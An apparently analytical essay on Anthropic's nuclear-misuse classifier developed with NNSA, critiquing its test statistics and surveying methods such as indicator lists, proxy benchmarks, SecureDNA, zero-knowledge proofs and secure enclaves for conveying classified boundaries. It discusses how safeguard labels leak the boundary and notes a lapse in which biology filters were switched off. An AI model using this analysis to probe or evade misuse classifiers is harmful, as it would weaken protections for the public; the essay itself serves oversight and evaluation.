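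Some government agencies still used an Anthropic model on very sensitive work despite the February order. In June, AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described recent cooperation between the company and US agencies on testing for security flaws. Senator Mark Warner, citing the general who heads the National Security Agency, said the model had broken into almost all of the classified systems within hours. That month Trump also signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. This could give nuclear experts another opportunity to test Claude, if both they and Anthropic take part.

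The courts then reached opposite conclusions about two versions of the Pentagon's label, which rested on different statutes. In late August a federal judge in California found the first version to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following week Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic and that the company was "back on the right side", but a day later Pentagon official Emil Michael replied that it was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

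On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

Explaining the appeals court's reasoning, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national security functions. The Pentagon objected to a developer's control over what its model will refuse, while NNSA had spent more than a year helping Anthropic use that control, through the classifier, against would-be bomb-makers. A government can consistently want a model to refuse strangers and obey government officers, but it is awkward for one department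 to distrust a company's safeguards while another helps build them.

It is not public whether NNSA's work with Anthropic stopped in 2026, continued, or stopped and later resumed. The Lutnick remark and the cooperation in June make a complete and lasting break less likely, but neither concerned NNSA. If the testing stopped in March and has not resumed, the agency has not examined Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as better at novel scientific reasoning than their predecessors. The classifier could still be running on Claude's traffic, using a list that NNSA based on its tests of much older models.

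## What the classifier's test results show

Anthropic reported that the nuclear classifier labeled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly, with a 94.8% detection rate and no false positives. The company concluded that the system "appears to strike the right balance" and suggested that it would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The detection rate is fairly solid evidence of how the classifier handled the kind of prompt that NNSA supplied. The evidence about legitimate discussions is much weaker, because the test seems to have contained few benign prompts.

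### Working back to the numbers

Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but its percentages nearly give the answer away. The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2% of concerning prompts that it missed, and those mistakes made up 3.8% of all its labels. If p is the concerning share of the test, then 0.052 × p = 0.038, so p is about 0.73. Roughly 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. (Rounding in the published figures could put the share anywhere between 71% and 75%.)

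A test with 231 concerning prompts and 85 benign ones would fit the percentages and the total of more than 300 that FedScoop reported, if the classifier missed 12 concerning prompts and mislabelled no benign ones. It would then have caught 219 of the 231 concerning prompts (94.8%) and labelled 304 of all 316 correctly (96.2%). These counts are inferred, and a few similar counts also fit, but any total between 300 and 350 implies fewer than 100 benign prompts.

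Both Anthropic and Axios gave the 96% accuracy figure first, though it is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would have been right 73% of the time in this test. On real traffic, where hardly anyone asks for help with a bomb, a classifier that flagged nothing would almost always be right.

The absence of false positives is encouraging, but 85 prompts are too few to show that the classifier rarely makes this mistake. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance (0.965⁸⁵) of getting through 85 of them without an error. This is an example of the rule of three: after n trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, which here is 3.5%. The three comes from solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate r, since ln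 0.05 ≈ −3. The true rate could be far lower, but the test can't distinguish a classifier that never flags a benign prompt from one that flags one in fifty.

The detection rate is less uncertain because the test had a larger number of concerning prompts. The classifier caught 219 of the 231, which is consistent with a true rate between about 91% and 97% if the test prompts resemble those it will receive in use.

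### When dangerous conversations are rare

A false positive rate of 3.5% may sound tolerable. It would be a serious problem on real traffic, where the proportions are nothing like those in the test. Assume, for illustration, that Claude has a million conversations about nuclear topics and that 100 of them are truly concerning. At the tested detection rate, the classifier catches 95 of the 100. The number of harmless conversations it flags alongside them depends on the false positive rate:

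| False positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Concerning conversations flagged | Precision | Benign test cases, all passed, needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 35,000 | 95 | 0.3% | about 85 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 30,000 |

At two minutes per flagged conversation, one person would need about 29 working weeks to review the flags in the first row and less than one week to review those in the second. Anthropic's published results are compatible with either row, and also with the third, in which about half of the flags are genuine.

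Nearly three quarters of the test prompts are concerning, which is sensible for measuring detection but leaves too few benign prompts to measure false positives well. As the last column of the table suggests, using 3,000 benign prompts would be an easy improvement. Writing hard concerning prompts takes NNSA's help, but most of the benign ones could come from nuclear engineering courses, hospital leaflets and newspapers, and nobody would need a clearance to label them.

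Real misuse may be even rarer than one conversation in 10,000. The best public evidence comes from biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its biological classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges there over eleven months. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search them all for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those, and deliberate red teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both good and bad uses.

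Contractors hired through vendors are not the general public, and Sonnet 5 may have missed things. Still, almost everything it flagged came from the company's own people or from testers doing their jobs. If only 10 of the hypothetical million conversations were concerning, the middle row of the table would show about 10 real flags and 1,000 false ones, and precision would fall from 9% to 1%.

The episode also exposed a kind of failure that no accuracy test would catch. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifiers' performance on test prompts made no difference. The nuclear classifier has a milder version of this problem by design, because at launch Anthropic ran it on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. If that percentage were 10, the classifier would catch about 9.5% of all concerning conversations, even while catching about 95% of those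 it checked.

### How hard the test was

All these calculations assume the 94.8% would hold in practice. There are several reasons to expect a lower figure, and they come from how the two sides built the test.

The test prompts were synthetic and not very subtle. Anthropic says that its synthetic data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges", whereas real conversations often fall into grey areas. Testing on clear examples shows that the classifier has learned the general distinction, but gives little information about borderline cases, which are the reason for involving NNSA. Anthropic also did not report testing the classifier against people trying to disguise what they wanted, although it warns that in biology, sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

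The prompts were not independent either. Anthropic generated them from examples that NNSA supplied, so many may have been variations on the same few ideas. If the 85 benign prompts came from only 10 originals, and the classifier treated every variation on an original the same way, the test would amount to 10 trials, and the actual false positive rate could be as high as 26%. That is a worst case, since rewording a prompt can easily change a classifier's response, but the rule of three understates the possible error rate whenever the cases resemble one another.

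Anthropic also refined the classifier in the same cycle as it tested it, which is a good way to improve a classifier but can make its test scores misleading. If an engineer fixes the errors found in one round and then reruns the same prompts, the score will rise even if the fixes work only for those prompts. The usual precaution is to keep some cases unseen during development and use them once at the end. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a set like this. If the company generated fresh prompts for every round, the problem is smaller, though the new prompts would still have come from the same kind of source.

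NNSA wrote the indicator list and also confirmed the test's labels, so the test measured how faithfully Anthropic had turned that list into software. It could not measure whether the list was complete, because a type of conversation missing from the list would probably be missing from the test too. If the list covered 80% of the conversations that should worry NNSA, and the classifier caught none of the others, its real detection rate would be 76%, while the published score would still be 94.8%.

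Only people with similar knowledge could have exposed such a gap. A second group of cleared experts, perhaps at a laboratory that did not help write the list of indicators, could have written its own prompts without seeing the list. That would have been a much harder test, and NNSA could have arranged it without telling Anthropic anything secret beyond the score.

### What happened on real conversations

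Within weeks or months of starting to use the classifier, Anthropic had evidence that it produced false positives. Events in the Middle East had brought nuclear weapons into the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic reported these false positives in the same announcement in which it reported none in testing.

The tool that reviews flagged conversations together then identified these as harmless discussions of current events. Grouping would help because a single question about another country's enrichment plant is ambiguous, but when many users ask similar questions in the week the plant makes headlines, they are clearly responding to the news.

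A second step like this could make even a rather poor classifier useful. If the step cleared 99% of the false flags in the first row of the table and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would have about 350 harmless conversations and 90 concerning ones to read. Those percentages are invented, and Anthropic has not published real ones. But the step could clear a dangerous conversation by mistake, particularly if someone asked during a news event and sounded like everybody else.

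The classifier caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts as part of routine testing and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers were not writing prompts to fit the classifier or NNSA's list. But Anthropic does not say how many such prompts they sent or how many got through. Its announcement gives no other examples of real catches, and so none of an outsider who wanted a weapon.

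Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but not nuclear weapons. The company chose cases that were notable or novel, and it might well not disclose a nuclear case, so the absence of any is only weak evidence that nobody tried to misuse its models in this way.

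Missed conversations are harder to study than false flags because nobody reads the conversations that the classifier passes. To estimate how many it misses, someone would have to read a sample of unflagged ones. If a million conversations include 100 concerning ones and the classifier misses 5 of those, a reader would go through 200,000 unflagged conversations on average to find one miss. It would be more practical to read the conversations that scored just below the threshold, or to have testers slip concerning prompts into live traffic and count how many the classifier catches. The episode with the red teamers was an accidental version of the second method.

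Anthropic does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures for the nuclear classifier, but it has been recruiting people to judge the classifier's results. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) found 32 openings at the company for work on preventing harm, including one for an analyst of radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's listing, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), describes an analyst who reads real conversations, quickly decides whether each is benign research or a credible attempt at harm, and helps engineers tune the detection models. Candidates need a degree in a physics or nuclear field, or relevant experience, and Anthropic prefers those who know NNSA's guidelines. The listing includes no security clearance requirement. Such an analyst could supply the labels on real conversations that the original test lacked, but not the secret knowledge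 needed to label the hardest ones.

Anthropic made a different trade-off between catching harmful questions and blocking harmless ones in its newer biology classifier. When it launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. In August 2026 it announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. If the retrained classifier still catches everything it should, at least that share of the original diversions was unnecessary. Anthropic gives no detection rate, saying only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with both good and bad uses. The company still blocks some questions it thinks are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

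In testing, the nuclear classifier missed one concerning prompt in twenty and raised no false alarms, which suggests a strict threshold that flags conversations only at fairly high confidence. That makes sense for a tool that monitors conversations and passes suspicious ones on for review, since false flags would overwhelm the reviewers. If Anthropic wanted the classifier to block answers about nuclear weapons before users saw them, that miss rate would be harder to accept, because a determined user could keep rephrasing the question.

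### Whether Claude has anything to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, because a language model is only as good as its training data. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate classifier. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a bomb a magic trick and "security theater". *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article by Gault (2025), reported her view, and the AI Now Institute quotes the passage.

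The test results measure how well the classifier recognises worrying prompts. It would score much the same if Anthropic attached it to a model that couldn't answer physics questions, so the results don't show what the underlying model can do.

Anthropic built the classifier partly with future models in mind. It argues in its announcement that as models become more capable, it needs to watch whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge, but it does not claim that Claude could already do so. Even if Khlaaf is right about the models of 2025, Anthropic could still be right to build the safeguard before it was needed.

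A weak point in her argument is the step from "no secrets in the training data" to "no secrets in the answers". In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's CITP, says the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. His case shows that someone can arrive at classified information without having seen any, although a paper design is far from a bomb and Phillips was a person, not a language model.

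Whether a language model can do the same depends on how well it reasons from what it has read, and the evidence on that has changed since Khlaaf spoke. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. The system card for its successor describes an exercise in which five teams of biologists, each paired with specialists in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those two scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, apparently because the model made up for much of the missing expertise.

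Some findings in the same card also support Khlaaf. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with novel ideas and tended to converge on the same design however people prompted it. Some of the yield and dose figures it gave were guesses, which makes it a poor substitute for classified documents, at least for someone who can't tell which figures are wrong. Biology is also the easier case for a model, because scientists publish most of what they know about it. The public record may be thin on the steps that matter most in weapons design.

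Anthropic's risk thresholds have no nuclear category, which suggests that the company doesn't consider nuclear weapons the most pressing danger from Claude. The company may still consider them a real but lesser danger, because its *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that it covers only a small number of particularly salient risks.

Khlaaf's objection also leaves out one use of the classifier. It may identify people trying to build a weapon even when Claude can't help them, and a company would want to know about such users and close their accounts. The contents of the training data hardly matter for that purpose. But that purpose is more modest than keeping nuclear secrets from getting out, and it would make the classifier more a tool for investigating users than a barrier around the model.

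The disagreement is largely factual, and a published trial could settle most of it. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) provides a suitable standard: whether a model gives a non-expert material help, beyond what public tools and research offer, that would enable them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The paper applies this standard to nuclear weapons in principle, but none of the hazardous-knowledge questions it reports (1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry) are on nuclear topics.

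For a nuclear trial, NNSA could set two groups of physicists or engineers the same tasks in a secure environment, giving one group the model and the other only a search engine. Weapons experts could then mark the results on the 0-to-4 scale that Anthropic uses in biology. NNSA would not have to publish the tasks or the answers. A score close to 0, which means no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches, would support Khlaaf's claim for that model. A score of 2 or more would mean that Claude could help even an expert despite having no secret training data, and that there was useful information for the classifier to block.

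One expert's rating would not be enough. When three chemistry experts assessed Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. NNSA may also consider the score too sensitive to publish, since weapons programmes could use a high score to choose a chatbot.

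## Ways to convey a boundary without conveying the secret

In its work with Anthropic, NNSA wrote an indicator list, checked labels on invented conversations, and tested Claude in a secure environment. A government could also work through cleared employees at the company, approve harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, or use cryptography. These methods differ in what the developer learns, what the government withholds, what the developer can then do, and how they fail. Every useful method discloses something about the boundary, because the developer needs that information to move its safeguard to the right place.

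### Lists and labels

An indicator list describes the boundary in words. The agency gives the developer topics and details but withholds its reasons for including them, along with any topic too sensitive to name. The developer can then write training examples, build a classifier and instruct its reviewers without going back to the agency. That independence is the main attraction of a list, but handing one over makes an agency cautious, because a single leaked copy reveals everything on it. The main weakness, which Anthropic faced, is that a developer can't detect what the list leaves out or blurs.

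The developer can supply cases for cleared experts to label as concerning or benign. The experts don't disclose their reasons, but the developer can use the labels to train or test a classifier. Labels are most useful where a rule would be hard to write, since an expert may recognise a worrying conversation more easily than define one. But the developer gets no labels on dangers its staff didn't think to ask about, and the experts have time to label only a limited number of cases.

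### How much a label gives away

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information on average, enough to halve the remaining possibilities, and repeated halving quickly narrows the range. On the earlier hazard scale, the developer knew only that the line lay between 65 and 95. An expert's label on a question scored at 80 cuts that range to 15 points, whichever way the answer goes. After n well-chosen labels the range is 30/2ⁿ points, so five labels narrow it to less than one point.

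Suppose the developer always blocks from the bottom of the remaining range, and receives 100 questions for each point on the scale, as in the earlier example:

| Labels received | Points within which the line must lie | Most harmless questions it could refuse needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 15 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 750 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 375 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 188 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 94 |

The last two columns fall together because needless refusals come only from uncertainty about the line, and whatever reduces the developer's uncertainty also reduces that of anyone else who sees the same labels. In any format, the few labels that calibrate a safeguard also disclose the line. An agency can only decide how precisely to convey the line, and to whom.

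The limit is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the labels reveal where the line is but not why it is there. An engineer who learned that the line was at 80 would still not know how to do anything above 80. But a weapons programme would learn which subjects the government thought worth protecting, which could help it in the same way as a bare list of hard steps.

A real boundary also has many more parts than a line on one scale. If it covered 200 topics, each with its own line somewhere in a 30-point range, locating every line to within one point would take about 1,000 labels. NNSA checked roughly 300 labels for the nuclear classifier, and most of them probably carried far less than one bit, because Anthropic already had an expected label for each prompt. If Anthropic was 95% sure of each label, NNSA's verdicts carried about 0.29 bits each on average, or fewer than 90 bits in total.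 NNSA therefore revealed little, and the test settled few borderline cases for the same reason.

An agency might try to protect the line by giving a wrong label one time in ten. Each label would then carry about 0.53 bits, and the developer, like anyone else, would need roughly twice as many labels to locate the line with the same precision. The wrong labels would slow the leak only by slowing the calibration, and the developer would be training its classifier partly on errors.

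### Testing behind closed doors

A government can also keep its questions secret by having cleared testers put them to the model in a secure environment and give the developer only a summary, such as a score or a verdict. In May 2026 CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The tests would take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

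The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the centre had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with weaker guardrails. This matters because evaluators learn little about what information a model can provide if it refuses every question, and a user who got past the refusals could obtain all of it.

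A summary helps a developer decide whether to release a model or add safeguards around a whole subject, but it is a poor guide to where the boundary should go. If a model gets a worrying score, its developer knows that some answers concerned the testers, but not which ones or why. The developer can block more nuclear questions and ask for another test, but may block the wrong questions.

A developer would gradually learn more from repeated tests. If it changes how the model handles one topic and the score falls, it has in effect learned the agency's label for that topic. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) warns that people can reverse-engineer sensitive data even from summarised results. An agency can limit the number of tests, or report each result only as "low", "medium" or "high", which conveys at most 1.6 bits of information. Either precaution also makes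 the results less useful to the developer.

### Cleared employees

A company can employ people who are allowed to know the secret. The secret then reaches the company, but only a few employees learn it, and only inside approved rooms. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a partnership in which the laboratories would use its models for work that included nuclear security, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on AI safety. These researchers were to advise on the laboratories' uses of the models rather than decide what the public may ask ChatGPT.

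Such employees understand both the weapons material and the model, which few people at an agency or a company do. They could tell an agency that its draft list is too vague to train a classifier, or notice that a planned test would miss something the model does well.

Cleared employees may not discuss the secret with their colleagues, and even acting on it would reveal part of it. If a cleared employee approves some training examples and rejects others, colleagues who see the decisions are receiving labels. The same arithmetic applies to these labels, but the employee may also disclose more than the agency agreed to, because the employee makes small decisions every day, whereas an agency can review a whole batch of labels before sending it.

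### Questions that sit near the secret

A proxy question tests knowledge close to the dangerous material without containing any of it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which is public and has no nuclear questions. One version has 4,157 multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000.

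For the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three colours. Green covers general science, red covers the hazards themselves, and yellow covers expert knowledge in between. The benchmark's questions cover only yellow knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of something red. Experts flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped assess whether publication complied with US export controls.

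The method assumes that a model with little knowledge of the yellow material also has little knowledge of the red. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on these as on the published biology questions, both before and after unlearning, a technique for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. This suggests that the published questions were a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive ones, at least those in the same format and written by the same group of experts.

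The unlearning experiment also showed how a proxy can put the line in the wrong place. The larger model's score on the biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. But both models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, so Li and colleagues had removed some of the green knowledge along with the yellow.

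A later study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), weakened the evidence from WMDP scores. It gave three models the answer choices for WMDP's biology questions without the questions. The models still picked the right answer between 50% and 55% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. They could evidently identify many correct answers from the wording. Removing the questions that models could answer this way left 868. The finding also makes the comparison with the 122 withheld questions less convincing, because a model that exploited similar wording in both sets would get similar scores on both without knowing much biology.

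Developers have since moved towards questions that a model could not have found online. OpenAI worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific on a set of questions about obscure practical knowledge and failed experiments, and kept it unpublished. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) introduced another test, based on laboratory procedures that experts had carried out.

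Meta's test is closer to the original idea of a proxy. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's outside experts wrote 300 questions about biological agents that resemble the most dangerous ones but could do less harm. These questions can be demanding and realistic without giving instructions for a worst-case attack.

Experts can give a developer proxy questions and keep the dangerous knowledge to themselves. The developer can use the questions to compare models or to measure whether a safeguard has reduced a model's knowledge. It can't tell from the questions exactly where the real boundary lies, and a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since a model may answer questions about the pieces correctly without being able to combine them.

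Nuclear proxy questions would be harder to write because someone who knows the secrets would have to confirm that each question was close to the boundary but on the safe side of it. A large enough set of these questions would show roughly where the boundary lies, and officials might classify the set as a compilation.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test models on dangerous material without publishing the answers. Experts write questions with short, exact answers, hash each answer, and publish the questions with the hashes. A developer hashes its model's answer and looks for a match, so it can recognise a correct answer only if the model has already produced one. Each answer must have exactly one spelling, because any difference in wording produces an unrelated hash. The method doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, since anyone can hash both answers. Bricman notes that publishing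 only a total score would not fully prevent this kind of guessing, because someone could change one answer and see from the total whether the old one was right. The questions are also public, and for nuclear weapons they alone might show which details matter.

### Screening DNA against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem much like an AI developer's. They don't want to supply someone with the genes of a dangerous virus, but a public list of everything they check for would help people avoid the checks and might draw attention to new threats. Their customers, meanwhile, don't want to send trade secrets to whoever keeps the list. SecureDNA, a free screening system, compares the order with the list while keeping each hidden from the other side. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe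 how it works:

1. Scientists cut the sequences of known hazards into short pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long. They add variants of some pieces that would probably still work, and remove pieces that also occur in harmless organisms.
2. The system turns every piece into a hash using a secret key. The database stores only the hashes.
3. When an order arrives, the DNA company cuts it into pieces of the same length and disguises each one with a random number.
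4. Separate computers called keyservers apply the secret key to the disguised pieces and send them back. The company removes the disguise and is left with the keyed hashes.
5. The company sends those hashes to the database, which looks for exact matches and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

The disguise is easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose the piece of DNA is 2, the company's random number is 3 and the secret key is 5. The company sends 2³ = 8, and the keyserver returns 8⁵ = 32,768. The company takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2⁵, the value the database would store for that piece. The keyserver receives only the 8, and the company never receives the key. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so a real system uses a kind of arithmetic that makes this infeasible.

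Anyone who held the whole key could test guesses until they had reconstructed the list. SecureDNA therefore splits the key into shares, for example among five keyservers, at least three of which must cooperate to use it, and changes the shares regularly. The keyservers also limit how many pieces of DNA a company can check, because each yes-or-no answer labels a piece, and unlimited answers would eventually expose the list.

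Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. More than 99% of the sequences passed, and every sequence the system would have denied was closely related to the hazard it matched. These results are strong evidence that the system produces few false positives. The trial could not measure the detection rate because nobody had planted hazards among the orders.

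Someone still has to maintain a hidden list, and accounts differ on who can see its contents. Baum and colleagues write that by design nobody knows the whole list, since scientists can add entries without showing them to each other. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe a curator who fills the database and may see the sequences. They also found that a weakness in how the servers verified who was contacting them undermined the limits on queries. Version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the weakness.

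When Sherman and colleagues reported this weakness, SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, because all but a few newly discovered hazards already appear in public documents. A nuclear agency could not take that position, because it would use such a system only to keep its list secret.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, so that a country can't get credit for dismantling a fake, but the country won't let them measure the design. Engineers tried building electronic devices that would take the measurements and display only "valid" or "invalid", but each side had to worry that the other had tampered with the electronics.

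A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a physical version without electronic detectors. It compares an object with a reference warhead that inspectors already trust, perhaps because they picked it from a deployed missile:

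1. The host country, working alone, exposes sets of detectors to neutrons. Each detector starts with exactly the count that the reference warhead would later leave missing.
2. The inspector chooses an angle from which to examine the objects, and randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which object.
3. Both sides watch as a neutron beam passes through each object and adds to the counts.
4. If an object matches the reference, every detector ends with the same expected total, as though no object had been there. If it differs, a pattern appears.

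Suppose the expected total is 1,000, and the reference lets 400 neutrons register behind one spot and 700 behind another. The host preloads 600 and 300, so a genuine warhead gives 1,000 in both places. A fake that let through 500 at the first spot would give 1,100. The inspector learns nothing from a row of thousands, because anyone could have predicted it. (Real counts vary randomly, but the variation is also the same as it would be with no object present.)

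The host might cheat by presenting fakes along with detectors preloaded to match them. The random assignment makes this risky, because the host can't ensure that the genuine reference gets the one set of detectors preloaded to match it. If there are ten objects in total and a mismatch has a one-in-ten chance of being missed, the host escapes detection with a probability of 1/10 + 1/10 × 9/10 = 19%. A second independent round would cut that to under 4%. A host caught cheating also risks revealing the design, because the result is no longer flat.

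Philippe and colleagues used seven detectors to test the idea on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes hidden under a cover. The matching pattern passed, and they could tell altered patterns from it. They did not use an actual warhead. More recently, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presented working prototype software that uses zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads under a treaty. The software protects a country's records of its warheads rather than measurements of the warheads themselves.

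### What free text would require

SecureDNA looks for an exact match, and the warhead test compares an object with a trusted original. A chatbot conversation has no fixed text to match and no original to compare it with, which also rules out hash lists like those used for illegal images. Two questions that differ by a word may also fall on opposite sides of the boundary. SecureDNA's designers could calculate likely variants of a gene in advance because biology limits how much a gene can change and still work, but there is no such limit on how a question can be phrased.

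To check text against a hidden list, a developer would first have to convert each conversation into a code for its meaning, so that every phrasing of the same question got the same code. It could then compare the codes with the list, as SecureDNA does with pieces of DNA. But a system that could assign these codes reliably would already be a very good classifier. Someone who knew the secrets would also have to decide which distinctions the codes preserved, and the codebook could then be as revealing as a classification guide.

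In a more direct approach, the agency would build a secret classifier and run it on encrypted conversations, without the developer seeing the classifier or the agency seeing the conversations. Cryptographers can do this for small models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 such systems and found that the largest model run under conventional protection had 13 billion parameters. It estimates that a model with 70 billion would need minutes to hours of computing for every token (a short word or part of one).

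A classifier can be much smaller than a chatbot, and most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed handled small models that read text instead of writing it. Encrypted screening of a sample of conversations may therefore be closer to practical than their estimate for large models suggests. The label limit would still apply, because the developer would see a verdict on each conversation and could infer the boundary from enough of them.

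Zero-knowledge proofs face a deeper obstacle, because deciding whether a text would help a weapon-maker takes outside judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that checks which depend on an outside source of answers cannot in general be zero-knowledge, even if the checker has plenty of time. In the paper's example, a buyer who wants to confirm that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test must ask the laboratory about that molecule, and the question reveals what it is. The proof treats the outside answers as random, but real expert judgements have more structure, so particular zero-knowledge checks might still be possible.

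They also found a way round the obstacle. If the outside source digitally signs each answer, the owner of the secret can later prove things about the signed answers without showing them. For example, NNSA could label and sign a set of test conversations. The developer could then prove to an auditor that its classifier matched NNSA's labels on 95% of them, without showing the auditor the conversations or the labels. This would improve auditing, but it would not hide the conversations from NNSA, which sees every question it signs, or the boundary from the developer, which sees every label.

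### Private tests of private models

Researchers have made faster progress on testing a secret model with secret questions. Most earlier proposals protected only one side. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), many of them, including some that use zero-knowledge proofs, hide the model from the evaluator but let the model's owner see the test.

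The newer work mostly relies on secure enclaves, which are parts of a computer chip that encrypt the data they process so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a record of the software it is running. Both sides can check that record before sending in the model and the questions, and the enclave releases only the result they agreed on. This resembles the warhead inspectors' old electronic box, and it likewise requires trusting whoever made the electronics.

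The UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried the idea with harmless stand-ins, using GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The test took under two hours. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three standard safety tests on a small Llama model. Their enclave had no graphics processor, so 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor.

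*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports the first such test of a company's proprietary model with another organisation's private questions. The researchers tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered hazards that included chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The enclave used a graphics processor designed for this purpose, for which the researchers cite a computing overhead of less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

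The privacy was incomplete because Google could not rewrite all of its software for outsiders to inspect, and Google's own services signed and checked the record of what the enclave was running. The evaluators knowingly accepted this for the AILuminate questions, but a nuclear agency would be unlikely to accept it for classified ones, particularly since a single broken enclave can leak the data, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. The test also used a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that ran on one graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

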